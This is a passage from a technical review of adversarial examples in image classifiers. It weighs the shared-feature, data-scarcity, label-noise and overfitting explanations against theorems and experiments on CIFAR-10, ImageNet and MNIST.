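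The test also does not show that every bug is fragile, because the attacker did not try to make the perturbations survive augmentation. Crawford and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on the strength of the augmentation.

### Other architectures and copied networks

Nakkiran's new networks had the same design as those in the ensemble. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that nobody knew whether the method would work across designs. They built a similar attack to fool chosen networks but not others, and tried it on ResNet50, VGG16 and DenseNet121. They allowed large changes, up to 32 brightness steps, to make transfer more likely.

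When the attacker optimized examples to fool one network and spare another, they fooled the second network less than 3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on ImageNet. Examples from an ordinary attack had fooled the same networks between 38% and 80% of the time. So an attacker can find faults that one network has and another specific network lacks, even when both classify large, detailed photographs.

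The harder test, which is closer to Nakkiran's, is to include only a stand-in for the spared network. Between 3% and 11% of examples still fooled the spared network on CIFAR-10, and between 21% and 31% did on ImageNet. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because Wang and colleagues made each stand-in by resetting the last layer of the spared network and training it again, so the two were similar. Transfer was higher with less similar stand-ins. When they tried to spare a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, transfer was 41.8% with a smaller VGG11 as the stand-in, 30.7% with a larger VGG19, and 20.0% with both.

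Using more stand-in networks removes more of what the networks share, which fits Nakkiran's success with ten. But Nakkiran's near-zero transfer was measured on only one network design and on small images. On ImageNet, an attacker with few stand-ins cannot isolate a single network's faults as cleanly. Whatever still transfers may be a useful pattern or a mistake that both networks make.

A fault can also pass from a network to a copy trained on its answers. Companies that sell access to a network want to detect when a competitor has made such a copy. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, looked for adversarial examples that a network and its copies misclassify in the same way, but that networks trained independently on the true labels do not. They used 18 copies and 18 independent networks in the search. On CIFAR-10,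 the resulting examples perfectly separated new copies from new independent networks, although adversarial training of the copy could defeat the test.

The copies did not share the original's weights and learned only from its labels, so those labels must have carried traces of its peculiar mistakes. This complicates the narrow definition of a bug as a blind spot of one set of weights, since at least some blind spots reappear in a network with different weights if it learns from the first network's labels. As in Nakkiran's case, though, the search selected for the property it was meant to demonstrate, so it shows that some faults are inheritable but not that most are.

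### The reply: no transfer, no features

Ilyas and colleagues accept that Nakkiran's adversarial examples do not exploit non-robust features, and they see no conflict with their own thesis.

Engstrom and colleagues went further and argued that the result supports their theory. If adversarial examples transfer because networks share useful patterns, then examples built not to transfer should contain no such patterns, and a new network should learn nothing from them, as Nakkiran found. Engstrom's group also added Nakkiran's images to their earlier comparison of transfer and learning across five architectures. The images showed almost no transfer and almost no learning, so the new point fell close to the trend of the others.

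The reply is right about one direction of the link between transfer and useful patterns. In two independent sets of experiments, a new network learned nothing from examples that did not transfer. But the theory also requires that other examples transfer because of useful patterns. The ensemble attack cannot test this because it removes useful patterns and shared faults together.

Some evidence also suggests that transfer depends on more than shared patterns. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) made adversarial examples for a network that classifies handwritten digits. On average, the examples fooled other networks of the same design 8% of the time and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, 74% of the time. The forests were probably just easy to fool, since networks of the same design should have been the easier targets if only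 shared patterns mattered.

Engstrom and colleagues also disputed Nakkiran's description of PGD as "leaking" features into its examples. They argued that if the leak were slight, a network trained on the shifted-label set would mostly follow the visible content, and in their own experiment it did not. But in Nakkiran's L-infinity version, the visible content had the greater influence.

Engstrom and colleagues stress in their reply that fixing bugs would leave the non-robust features in place. By the same reasoning, though they do not dwell on it, an attacker denied every pattern that the networks share could still exploit the bugs, which were enough to fool the network on nearly 99% of images in Nakkiran's experiment.

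### Existence is not frequency

Nakkiran summarizes that standard PGD finds features, but that bugs are abundant too. Bugs are abundant in the sense that the ensemble attack found one near almost every image, but this does not show that ordinary attacks often find bugs.

The transfer table does not show how often adversarial examples are bugs. In it, 52.1% of ordinary L-infinity examples transferred, but some of the other 47.9% may also have contained useful patterns. Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, blue could add only 1.5 points instead of 3. PGD would still use all 1.5 points, along with the quirk, and the score would rise to +2.5 in f and −0.5 in the others. The example would not transfer, although it contained as much of the useful pattern as the budget allowed.

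Katzir and Elovici had the same difficulty on a larger scale. They trained 101 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, attacked one of them and tested the resulting examples on the other 100. The attack had no ensemble term, yet on average an example fooled only 36% of the other networks, and only 23% gave it the same wrong label. They attribute this to the starting weights, which they think determine where the boundary between classes lies when training data are sparse.

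The low rates show that identically trained networks often disagree about adversarial examples. But they are weak evidence of bugs, because the attack was designed to stop very close to the attacked network's boundary. An example that has barely crossed one network's boundary will often fall short of another's, even if both networks respond to the same blue tint. The results also varied more between starting photographs than between perturbations of the same photograph, so the position of the original image seems to matter too.

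Estimating how common bugs are requires measuring each adversarial example from an ordinary attack. When Crawford and colleagues did this, the share of bugs depended strongly on how much the attack was allowed to change the input. Finding a bug does not always require a special attack. In a toy problem with black and white images, Nakkiran traced an ordinary network's vulnerability to overfitting and wrong labels.

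## The case for too little training data

A network trained on a limited number of examples also learns some patterns that appear in them only by chance. It may still classify ordinary images well, because the effects of these patterns tend to cancel out, but an attacker can alter an image so that the effects add up. On this view, networks are vulnerable because a dataset large enough for ordinary accuracy can be far too small for robust accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that this happens in one simple problem, whatever the learning method. Later experiments strongly support the idea that more data helps adversarial training, but little evidence suggests that it makes standard training robust.

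### One example or fifty-five

Like the problem that Ilyas and colleagues analysed, this one has two Gaussian clouds of points in d dimensions, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, with means θ and −θ. But here the noise is independent across coordinates and has the same standard deviation σ in each. Schmidt and colleagues set the length of θ to about √d, so a typical coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and they let σ grow as the fourth root of d.

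For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072, its square root is about 55 and its fourth root is about 7.4. Ignoring constants, each coordinate has a signal of 1 and noise of 7.4. A single coordinate is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but all 3,072 together are useful.

The learner can be very simple. It multiplies each of n training examples by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier:

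w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ and f(x) = sign(w · x)

Suppose every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the learner sees one example. Its weights are mostly noise, and each has the right sign only about 55% of the time. It still classifies about 84% of new examples correctly. A new positive example scores 3,072 on average, one point per coordinate, and the errors in the weights largely cancel because they are unrelated to the noise in the new example. With a somewhat smaller σ, the error rate falls below 1%, which is the case the theorem covers.

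Now suppose an attacker has an L-infinity budget of 0.25, a quarter of the signal. With one training example, the weights have an average size of about 6, so by Goodfellow and colleagues' rule the attacker can lower the score by 0.25 × 6 × 3,072, or about 4,600. An error in a single weight has little effect, but under attack the effects of all 3,072 errors add up.

More examples reduce the noise in each weight to 7.4/√n. At n = 55 it is as small as the signal.

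| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Ordinary accuracy | Average score under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 84% | −1,530 | 31% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 99.8% | 1,500 | 92% |
| 55 | 1.2 | over 99.9% | 2,170 | over 99.9% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for budgets up to 0.25, this averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1% once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d. Ignoring constants and treating ε as fixed, robust accuracy in 3,072 dimensions requires about 55 examples, while ordinary accuracy requires one. The theorem gives a rate of growth rather than an exact count, and in this calculation ten examples already do fairly well. The gap disappears for budgets below one quarter of d^(−1/4), or about 0.03 here, because one example is then enough for robust accuracy.

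### Why a cleverer method would not help

The harder half of the theorem is that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues treat θ as random, with each coordinate following a bell curve of width 1, and argue as follows:

1. After seeing n examples, a learner can narrow θ down to a cloud of possibilities around some vector z, which is a shrunken version of the average w.
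2. As far as the learner can tell, new positive examples scatter around z and new negative ones around −z, with the same spread.
3. The attacker subtracts z from every positive example and adds it to every negative one. Both classes now scatter around zero in the same way, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.
4. The budget permits this attack if no coordinate of z is larger than ε. A typical coordinate of z has size √(n/(σ² + n)), so with σ² near √d the attack stays within the budget as long as n is below roughly ε²√d/log d.

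With few examples, z is short, and a small change is enough to erase everything the learner knows about the classes.

A robust classifier exists for this problem, since one that used θ itself as its weights would still score 2,304 on average under the attack. The only fault is that the learner has too few examples to find it. Each coordinate is a robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because its average agreement with the label falls only from 1 to 0.75 under the attack. But the one-example classifier's score is a useful, non-robust feature by the same definition, because it is positive on average without an attack and negative with one. Nakkiran objected to this looseness in the definition.

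Transfer between classifiers distinguishes the two explanations better. In the worked example, an attack on one classifier would lower the score of a second, trained on a different single example, by only about 80 points instead of 4,600. The perturbation in the proof fools all learning methods, but only if they were trained on the same examples. Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks transferred between networks whose training sets shared no images, which this model does not readily explain.

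The assumptions also don't match photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly related and some patterns are much less noisy than others. Schmidt and colleagues regard the simplicity as a strength, because the lower bound also applies to any harder problem that contains this one. That is true, but whether photographs contain it has to be tested empirically. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on data and robustness in *It Is All About Data* and noted that most formal results in this area assume similarly simple distributions.

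### Black-and-white data

Schmidt and colleagues' second model shows how much the results depend on the data distribution. Each of the two classes has a template of d values, all +1 or −1, and the second template is the first with every sign flipped. Each value in an example matches its class template with probability ½ + τ, where τ shrinks as d^(−1/4). For d = 3,072 and ignoring constants, each value matches about 63% of the time. One training example can again be enough for ordinary accuracy.

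A linear classifier again needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust at the budgets where it can be. For budgets above 3τ, no linear classifier has a small robust error, however much data it learns from. But a classifier that first rounds every value to the nearer of −1 and +1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. For example, if the attacker lowers a +1 to 0.3, rounding restores it. With this nonlinear step, a single example is enough for robust accuracy as well.

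Thresholding also works on real images that are nearly black and white. Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the networks needed far fewer examples to become robust. At an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the layer alone gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs are full of intermediate values. So the right architecture, where it is known, can partly make up for a shortage of data.

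### Adversarial training with more photographs

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether the gap exists in real images by training networks on larger and larger subsets of three datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, adversarial training fitted the training images almost perfectly under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. This overfitting made the researchers suspect that the dataset was too small.

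Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by adding images without labels. Robustness mostly requires that a network's output stay the same in the neighbourhood of an input, and a trainer can enforce that without knowing the right label. They proved that in the Gaussian problem, unlabelled examples can close the gap almost as well as labelled ones, provided there are enough labels for ordinary accuracy. For CIFAR-10 their procedure was:

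1. Train a network in the standard way on the 50,000 labelled images.
2. Use it to label 500,000 more images, which they picked from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, leaving out any that were close to test images.
3. Train a new network on all 550,000 images, with a loss that also penalises changes in its output under attack.

With perturbations limited to the usual 8/255, robust accuracy was 62.5% with the extra images and 55.4% for the same kind of training without them. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The first 100,000 extra images accounted for about half the gain. More elaborate alterations of the labelled images, which usually improve ordinary accuracy, had almost no effect on robust accuracy, so the benefit seems to require new images.

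SVHN allowed a cleaner check because its extra images have true labels that researchers can hide. With 73,000 labelled images, robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 was 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images with machine-made labels raised it to 86.0%. Using the true labels for those images gave 86.4%, so almost all of the gain came from the extra images rather than from the accuracy of their labels.

### Generated images and the best results so far

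Half a million suitable photographs are hard to find for most tasks, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much these images contribute. They adversarially trained the same network on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and generated images, drawing the latter from a pool of 50 million, and attacked each trained version with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255.

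| Share of generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The gain of 17 points is very large for a change in the data alone. It may be smaller for other networks, because this one was a vision transformer, a design that tends to overfit small datasets. Ordinary and robust accuracy rose together, so at least part of the usual loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training is due to a lack of data.

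A larger version of the network, trained for longer, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on ordinary images. This is the best CIFAR-10 result from 2025 and is close to the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench, 75.28%. The best CIFAR-10 figure had risen from Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% in 2017 to about 71% by 2023. When Bunzel surveyed RobustBench in July 2026, its newest entry still dated from 2024. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the leading network had 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% ordinary accuracy.

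*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) varied the number of generated CIFAR-10 images from none to 50 million and found that quantity still matters. Adding the diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal for the classifier further improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

If data were the whole problem, enough of it should bring robust accuracy close to 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far it could go. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings of differing quality. They then fitted curves to the loss on attacked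 test images, of which the main one has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs, and B and E also depend on the quality of the images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, so increasing N and D cannot reduce the loss below E.

According to the fit, earlier record-holding networks were too large for their datasets. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat a previous record-holder with 267 million. The best network from this work is the RobustBench entry with 300 million synthetic training images and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was trained on 500 million samples, counting repeats.

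But even with unlimited images of perfect quality, predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

To find out what the last 10% consists of, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of the research team and GPT-4 classify the attacked images that their best network got wrong, which were 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

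They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the picture no longer fitted its original label. In 39% of these, the altered image looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object. The usual assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the true label intact is therefore wrong for a noticeable share of these small images, at least when the attacker has to fool a robust network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

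The agreement between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but both are uncertain. The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the largest network in the fit, and it assumes the same type of network and training. Wu and colleagues scored slightly above 73.71% with a different architecture and a pool of 50 million generated images instead of 300 million. The human estimate rests on three people, and the attack didn't cause all their errors. They were about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions of the same images, which implies that they misread roughly 11% of those too. Poor originals could therefore explain about 3 of the missing 10 points.

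The exact ceiling is uncertain, but it is well above current results. Networks still score about 15 points below people on the same benchmark, and the scaling curves suggest that more data and computation would close that gap only very slowly.

### Does more data make standard training robust?

All of these gains came from adversarial training. The averaging classifier in the Gaussian theorem becomes robust with enough data without ever seeing an adversarial example, which might seem to suggest that more data could be enough on its own.

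Carmon and colleagues also tried standard training on the same 550,000 photographs that had produced 62.5% robust accuracy. This network classified 96.4% of ordinary test images correctly, slightly more than the one trained on the original 50,000 images. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 0%, so the extra data had brought no measurable robustness at this budget.

An elevenfold increase is arguably small. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image models, most of them trained by standard methods, on datasets ranging from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet photographs with random perturbations, geometric masks, blurring and similar changes, and recorded how often a previously correct answer became wrong. A tenfold increase in data lowered this rate by about 3.2 percentage points on average.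 Their fitted line falls from about 36% for the smallest dataset to 23% for the largest, which has some 18,000 times as many images.

Even this modest effect probably overstates the benefit of more data. The models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and a tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of 13.4 points. Careful curation could also make up for quantity, since the most robust model, DINOv2-G, slightly outperformed models trained on roughly 155 times as many images. More importantly, no attacker used the model's gradients to make these changes to the images, and many of the changes were plainly visible, so models that cope better with masks and blur may be just as vulnerable to PGD.

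Researchers who want robust models at that scale still add adversarial training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used it in the initial training of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, and in the later training of LLaVA, a model that follows instructions about images.

The Gaussian theorem and Carmon and colleagues' result are compatible, because the theorem assumes equal noise in every direction. Under that assumption, the most accurate classifier is also robust, and more data brings the learner closer to it. In Ilyas and colleagues' example with a coarse and a fine coordinate, the fine one is far less noisy, so the most accurate classifier depends on it and is fragile, and more data brings the learner closer to that fragile classifier. Photographs seem to resemble the second case, which would explain why extra images help little until adversarial training penalises fragile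 patterns, and then help a lot.

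## The case for overfitting and wrong labels

Training sets contain mislabelled images, and standard training usually continues until the network fits almost every example, including the mislabelled ones. An exact fit to every training label is called interpolation. A network that interpolates wrong labels can still classify new images well, because each memorised error may affect only a small region around one training image. Few new images fall into such a region by chance, but an attacker can move an image into one. More data does not remove this weakness if the new examples contain errors at the same rate.

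### Black and white squares

Nakkiran built a toy problem in which a network becomes vulnerable only through overfitting and wrong labels. Each image has 3,072 values, as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, and they are all +1 in a white image and all −1 in a black one. Nakkiran adds random noise between −0.1 and +0.1 to each value separately and gives 10% of the images the wrong label. Nakkiran argues that these data contain no non-robust features under any reasonable definition.

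A linear rule that adds up the values and checks the sign classifies every image correctly. It withstands L-infinity changes of up to 0.9, nearly half the distance between black and white. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 could then change its output on almost every test image. When training stopped after one epoch (one pass through the training images), the network was robust. The network apparently learned the simple rule first and became fragile only while fitting the wrong labels.

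The effect requires both wrong labels and pixel noise. Without wrong labels, the simple rule fits every training image, so fitting the data doesn't require a more complicated one. Without pixel noise, all white images are identical, and no network can classify some of them as white and others as black. Pixel noise gives each mislabelled image a slightly different pattern, which the network can memorise, but only if its output changes from one class to the other over a very short distance.

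The wrong labels account for part of the fragility. Two white images differ by at most 0.2 in any value, and about 500 white training images are labeled "black". Whatever the network's architecture, every white test image is therefore within 0.2 of an image that the network has learned to classify as black. But the ResNet18 failed at perturbations of 0.01, so its wrong answers must have spread well beyond the mislabeled training images.

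Ilyas and colleagues accepted the squares as a demonstration that overfitting can produce adversarial examples.

### One memorised error per cluster

A theorem from Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, makes the arithmetic general. Suppose that N balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of the data, that each ball contains at least a share c₂/N, and that all inputs within a ball have the same true class. Draw m training examples and flip each label with probability η. If

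m ≥ (N / (η c₂)) · ln(N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can fool any classifier that fits all m labels on at least a share c₁ of inputs. The proof has four steps:

1. A random training example falls in a given ball and gets a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/N.
2. The chance that none of the m examples does so is at most exp(−ηc₂m/N), which is no more than δ/N for the m above.
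3. Adding this chance over all N balls gives a probability of at most δ that some ball contains no mislabelled example.
4. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart. The attacker can therefore move any input in a ball onto a mislabelled training example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer because it has fitted the wrong label.

If ten equal clusters cover all the data, 1% of labels are wrong and the required confidence is 95%, the formula gives (10/0.01) × ln(10/0.05), or about 5,300 examples. About 53 of these have wrong labels, roughly five per cluster. Every possible input then lies within the perturbation budget of a memorised error, so robust accuracy is zero. Ordinary accuracy can still be 100%, because the classifier may be right everywhere except at those 53 points.

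Real data may not form such tidy clusters. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) drops the assumption that each ball contains a single class. For two classes, let N be the number of balls needed to cover all the data, each with a radius of half the attacker's budget. If there are at least (8N/η) · ln(2N/δ) training examples, an attacker can fool any interpolating classifier on at least a quarter of inputs. This result assumes much less about the data, but for the ten clusters it requires about 48,000 examples and gives a weaker guarantee.

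Both theorems require a number of examples that grows with N, which can be enormous in high dimensions. For a budget of 0.2, the number of balls needed to cover the space of MNIST-sized images, which have 784 values, is hundreds of digits long. Yet networks trained on about 50,000 MNIST images with added label noise are already vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal also proved that no better general theorem is possible. For points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can fit a number of noisy examples that grows exponentially with the dimension and still be robust on nearly all inputs, because the training points are so far apart that few inputs lie near a memorised error.

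Wrong labels alone therefore cannot explain why image networks are vulnerable. How a network classifies the points between its training examples must matter too, as it did for the ResNet18 and the squares. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that training favours functions that spread each memorised error over a wide region, particularly in directions in which real data do not vary.

### Wrong labels in real datasets

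Experiments with added label noise fit this account. When Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images and gave random labels to a growing share of them, error under attack rose sharply, while ordinary error rose much more slowly. In a simpler test, they made a training set by copying one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, adding different random noise to each copy and flipping some labels. Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class in the network's internal representation, as expected if an attack moves an image towards a memorised error. Adversarial examples were far rarer early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

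Sanyal and colleagues also inspected every image in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets that adversarially trained networks misclassified, and found that several had plainly incorrect labels. Networks with standard training had fitted these labels. This comparison overstates the difference between the two kinds of training, because the search missed any incorrect label that the adversarially trained networks had also memorised.

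A more controlled test gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000. A network with standard training fitted all the training labels. An adversarially trained network failed to fit the labels of 997 images, 994 of which had random labels. It must therefore still have fitted most of the wrong labels.

Adversarially trained networks also tend to fail to learn correct labels on unusual images. If a training set contains only one picture of a rare kind of cat, the network has little evidence that the label is correct. It then misclassifies similar cats in the test set. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical training and test images that an adversarially trained network got wrong and a standard one got right. This may partly explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

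Sanyal and colleagues conclude that removing wrong labels would not be enough to make networks robust, because networks are much more vulnerable than memorised errors alone would make them. They also constructed a problem with no wrong labels in which every linear classifier that separates the classes is vulnerable, but a classifier with a more intricate boundary is robust.

Paleka and Sanyal provide further evidence that wrong labels are not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability in CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet34 networks until they fit every training label, using three sets of labels: the original ones, a majority vote of three human annotators that was wrong about 9% of the time, and a set with the same share of random errors. The random errors made the network clearly less robust, but the human errors made it only slightly less robust than the original labels did. If 9% human errors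 make so little difference, the fewer errors in the original labels are unlikely to matter much.

Human labelling errors probably do less damage than random ones because people mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours for an attacker to exploit. The mislabelled images in this test scored higher on a measure of how much an image differs from the rest of the training set. Random errors also affect typical images, and Paleka and Sanyal proved that they do nearly as much harm as errors an adversary places deliberately, if the attacker has twice the perturbation budget and the training set is somewhat larger. Theorems and experiments that use random errors therefore probably overestimate the effect of ordinary labelling mistakes.

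Label noise may also increase a network's use of non-robust features. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes networks trained on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, with 20% to 100% of the labels replaced at random. As label noise increased, the networks went from favouring coarse patterns to using coarse and fine detail about equally. The paper treats coarse patterns as robust features, so it concludes that noisy labels lead networks to use more non-robust ones. This evidence is indirect because fine detail is only a rough stand-in for the features an attacker can reverse. If the conclusion is right, correcting labels would reduce both memorised errors and reliance on faint textures.

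Another approach keeps the labels as they are and reduces the influence of suspicious examples. *rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) replaced the usual training loss with one designed to be less sensitive to contaminated data. On three image datasets, this improved robustness to wrong labels and adversarial attacks, with competitive ordinary accuracy. The theoretical guarantees cover random label noise and infinitesimal changes to inputs, which are much smaller than the changes a budget of 8/255 allows.

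### Harmless on average, harmful under attack

Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data almost as well as possible. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) showed that such a model can be extremely vulnerable to adversarial examples. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a class, with more weights than training examples. They analysed the shortest of the many weight vectors that fit the data exactly in this setting.

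Fitting wrong labels can make a model fragile, as a simplified case shows. Suppose each of 1,000 training examples has a value of 0.1 in a coordinate that is zero for every other example, and each label is too high or too low by 1. A model can fit each error by giving that example's coordinate a weight of +10 or −10. New inputs are zero in all these coordinates, so the weights don't affect predictions on them. But together the weights have an L2 norm of 10 × √1000, or about 316, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 can change the prediction by about 31.6. With only ten training examples, the same attacker could change it by about 3.2.

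Hao and Zhang measure adversarial risk, the average squared error after the worst perturbation within an L2 budget α. For a linear model with learned weights w, it is at least

ordinary risk + α² × (average of ‖w‖²)

and at most twice that, so a model with long weights is fragile however accurate it is. They proved that as the number of examples grows, the ordinary risk of the shortest interpolating solution can fall to zero while its adversarial risk grows without limit. This happens even if the true relationship is robust, provided the noise in the labels isn't too small. Without noise, the learned weights are a projection of the true ones and cannot be longer, so the model stays robust.

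Hao and Zhang showed that, under some further conditions, the usual remedy of penalizing large weights cannot make both the standard and the adversarial risk small at any penalty strength. They obtained similar results for a simplified model of very wide two-layer networks, but not for deep networks as trained in practice.

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) showed that, for a broad class of regression problems, no other interpolating method avoids this problem. Any method that fits noisy labels very closely has extra loss under attack, which depends on the largest label error among the training points within the attacker's reach. More data puts more points within reach, so the largest error tends to grow. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". A method that leaves larger errors unfitted avoids this extra loss.

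In one simulation with a single input variable, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples lowered adversarial risk from 0.191 to 0.121 for a method that does not interpolate, but raised it from 1.233 to 2.246 for one that does. Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, as the network fitted the 300 training examples more closely, its ordinary error rose by 14%, but its error under attack more than doubled.

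The increase was smaller when the network used all the characteristics of the cars. This fits the theory, because training points are further apart in higher dimensions and fewer lie within the attacker's reach. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, and Sanyal and colleagues note that the classes in common image datasets are well separated. So the curse of sample size is probably much weaker for image classifiers at ordinary attack budgets than for the cars.

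### How smooth a network can be

The size of the network also limits how gently it can fit noisy labels. A function's Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input moves. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise level, meaning that it has fitted some of the noise, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

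√(nd/p)

A model can interpolate n training examples with about n parameters, but interpolating them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. If typical images are one unit apart, its output could then go from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.04. With 10 million parameters, the bound falls to about 4 and the distance grows to 0.5.

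The proof starts from the fact that, in high dimensions, a smooth function has almost the same value at nearly all inputs, so it is very unlikely to match labels that vary at random. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of fitting n random labels on d-dimensional inputs is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, up to logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

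The theorem assumes data that are spread out in a regular way. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region. They also found that if the number of examples grows fast enough with the dimension, no interpolating function of any size can stay smooth. The original theorem used squared error, but later work has extended such laws to common classification losses, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

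Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust ImageNet networks might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the networks researchers were training for robustness had 100 million to a billion. They called the estimate highly speculative, since it depends on a guess at how many dimensions photographs really occupy. The Lipschitz constant also measures how steep a network's function is at its steepest point, which may be far from most images.

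A large model may be necessary for smoothness, but size does not guarantee it. Hao and Zhang's models had more than enough parameters to fit their training data exactly, but fitting noise still made them fragile. The bound also applies only to models that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level avoids the bound, and they cite experiments with adversarial training as support.

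### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that, after a certain point, further adversarial training makes a network more robust on its training images but less robust on test images. They named this robust overfitting. It helps explain why adversarial training falls short, but not why networks with standard training are vulnerable.

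On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first lowered the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), and then declined. Other datasets showed the same pattern. The table gives robust accuracy on test images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
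| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, in which the trainer keeps the version of the network that classifies attacked held-out images most accurately. With 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, this gave a smaller network 53.1% robust accuracy, almost equal to its peak of 53.3%. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched newer methods that researchers had regarded as substantial improvements. Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images, but none of these worked better than early stopping alone. Only adding images with machine-made labels, combined with early stopping, significantly improved robust accuracy, to 59.8%.

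Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. This rules out a simple explanation in which the network just has too many parameters.

Dong, Liu and Shang proposed in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) that adversarial training itself creates wrong labels. The trainer perturbs a picture of a cat and keeps the label "cat", but the perturbation may have made the picture more ambiguous. If each perturbed picture now has a 10% chance of truly being something else, labelling them all "cat" amounts to at least 10% label noise. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels, which supports this idea, although those attacks targeted a robust network at test time.

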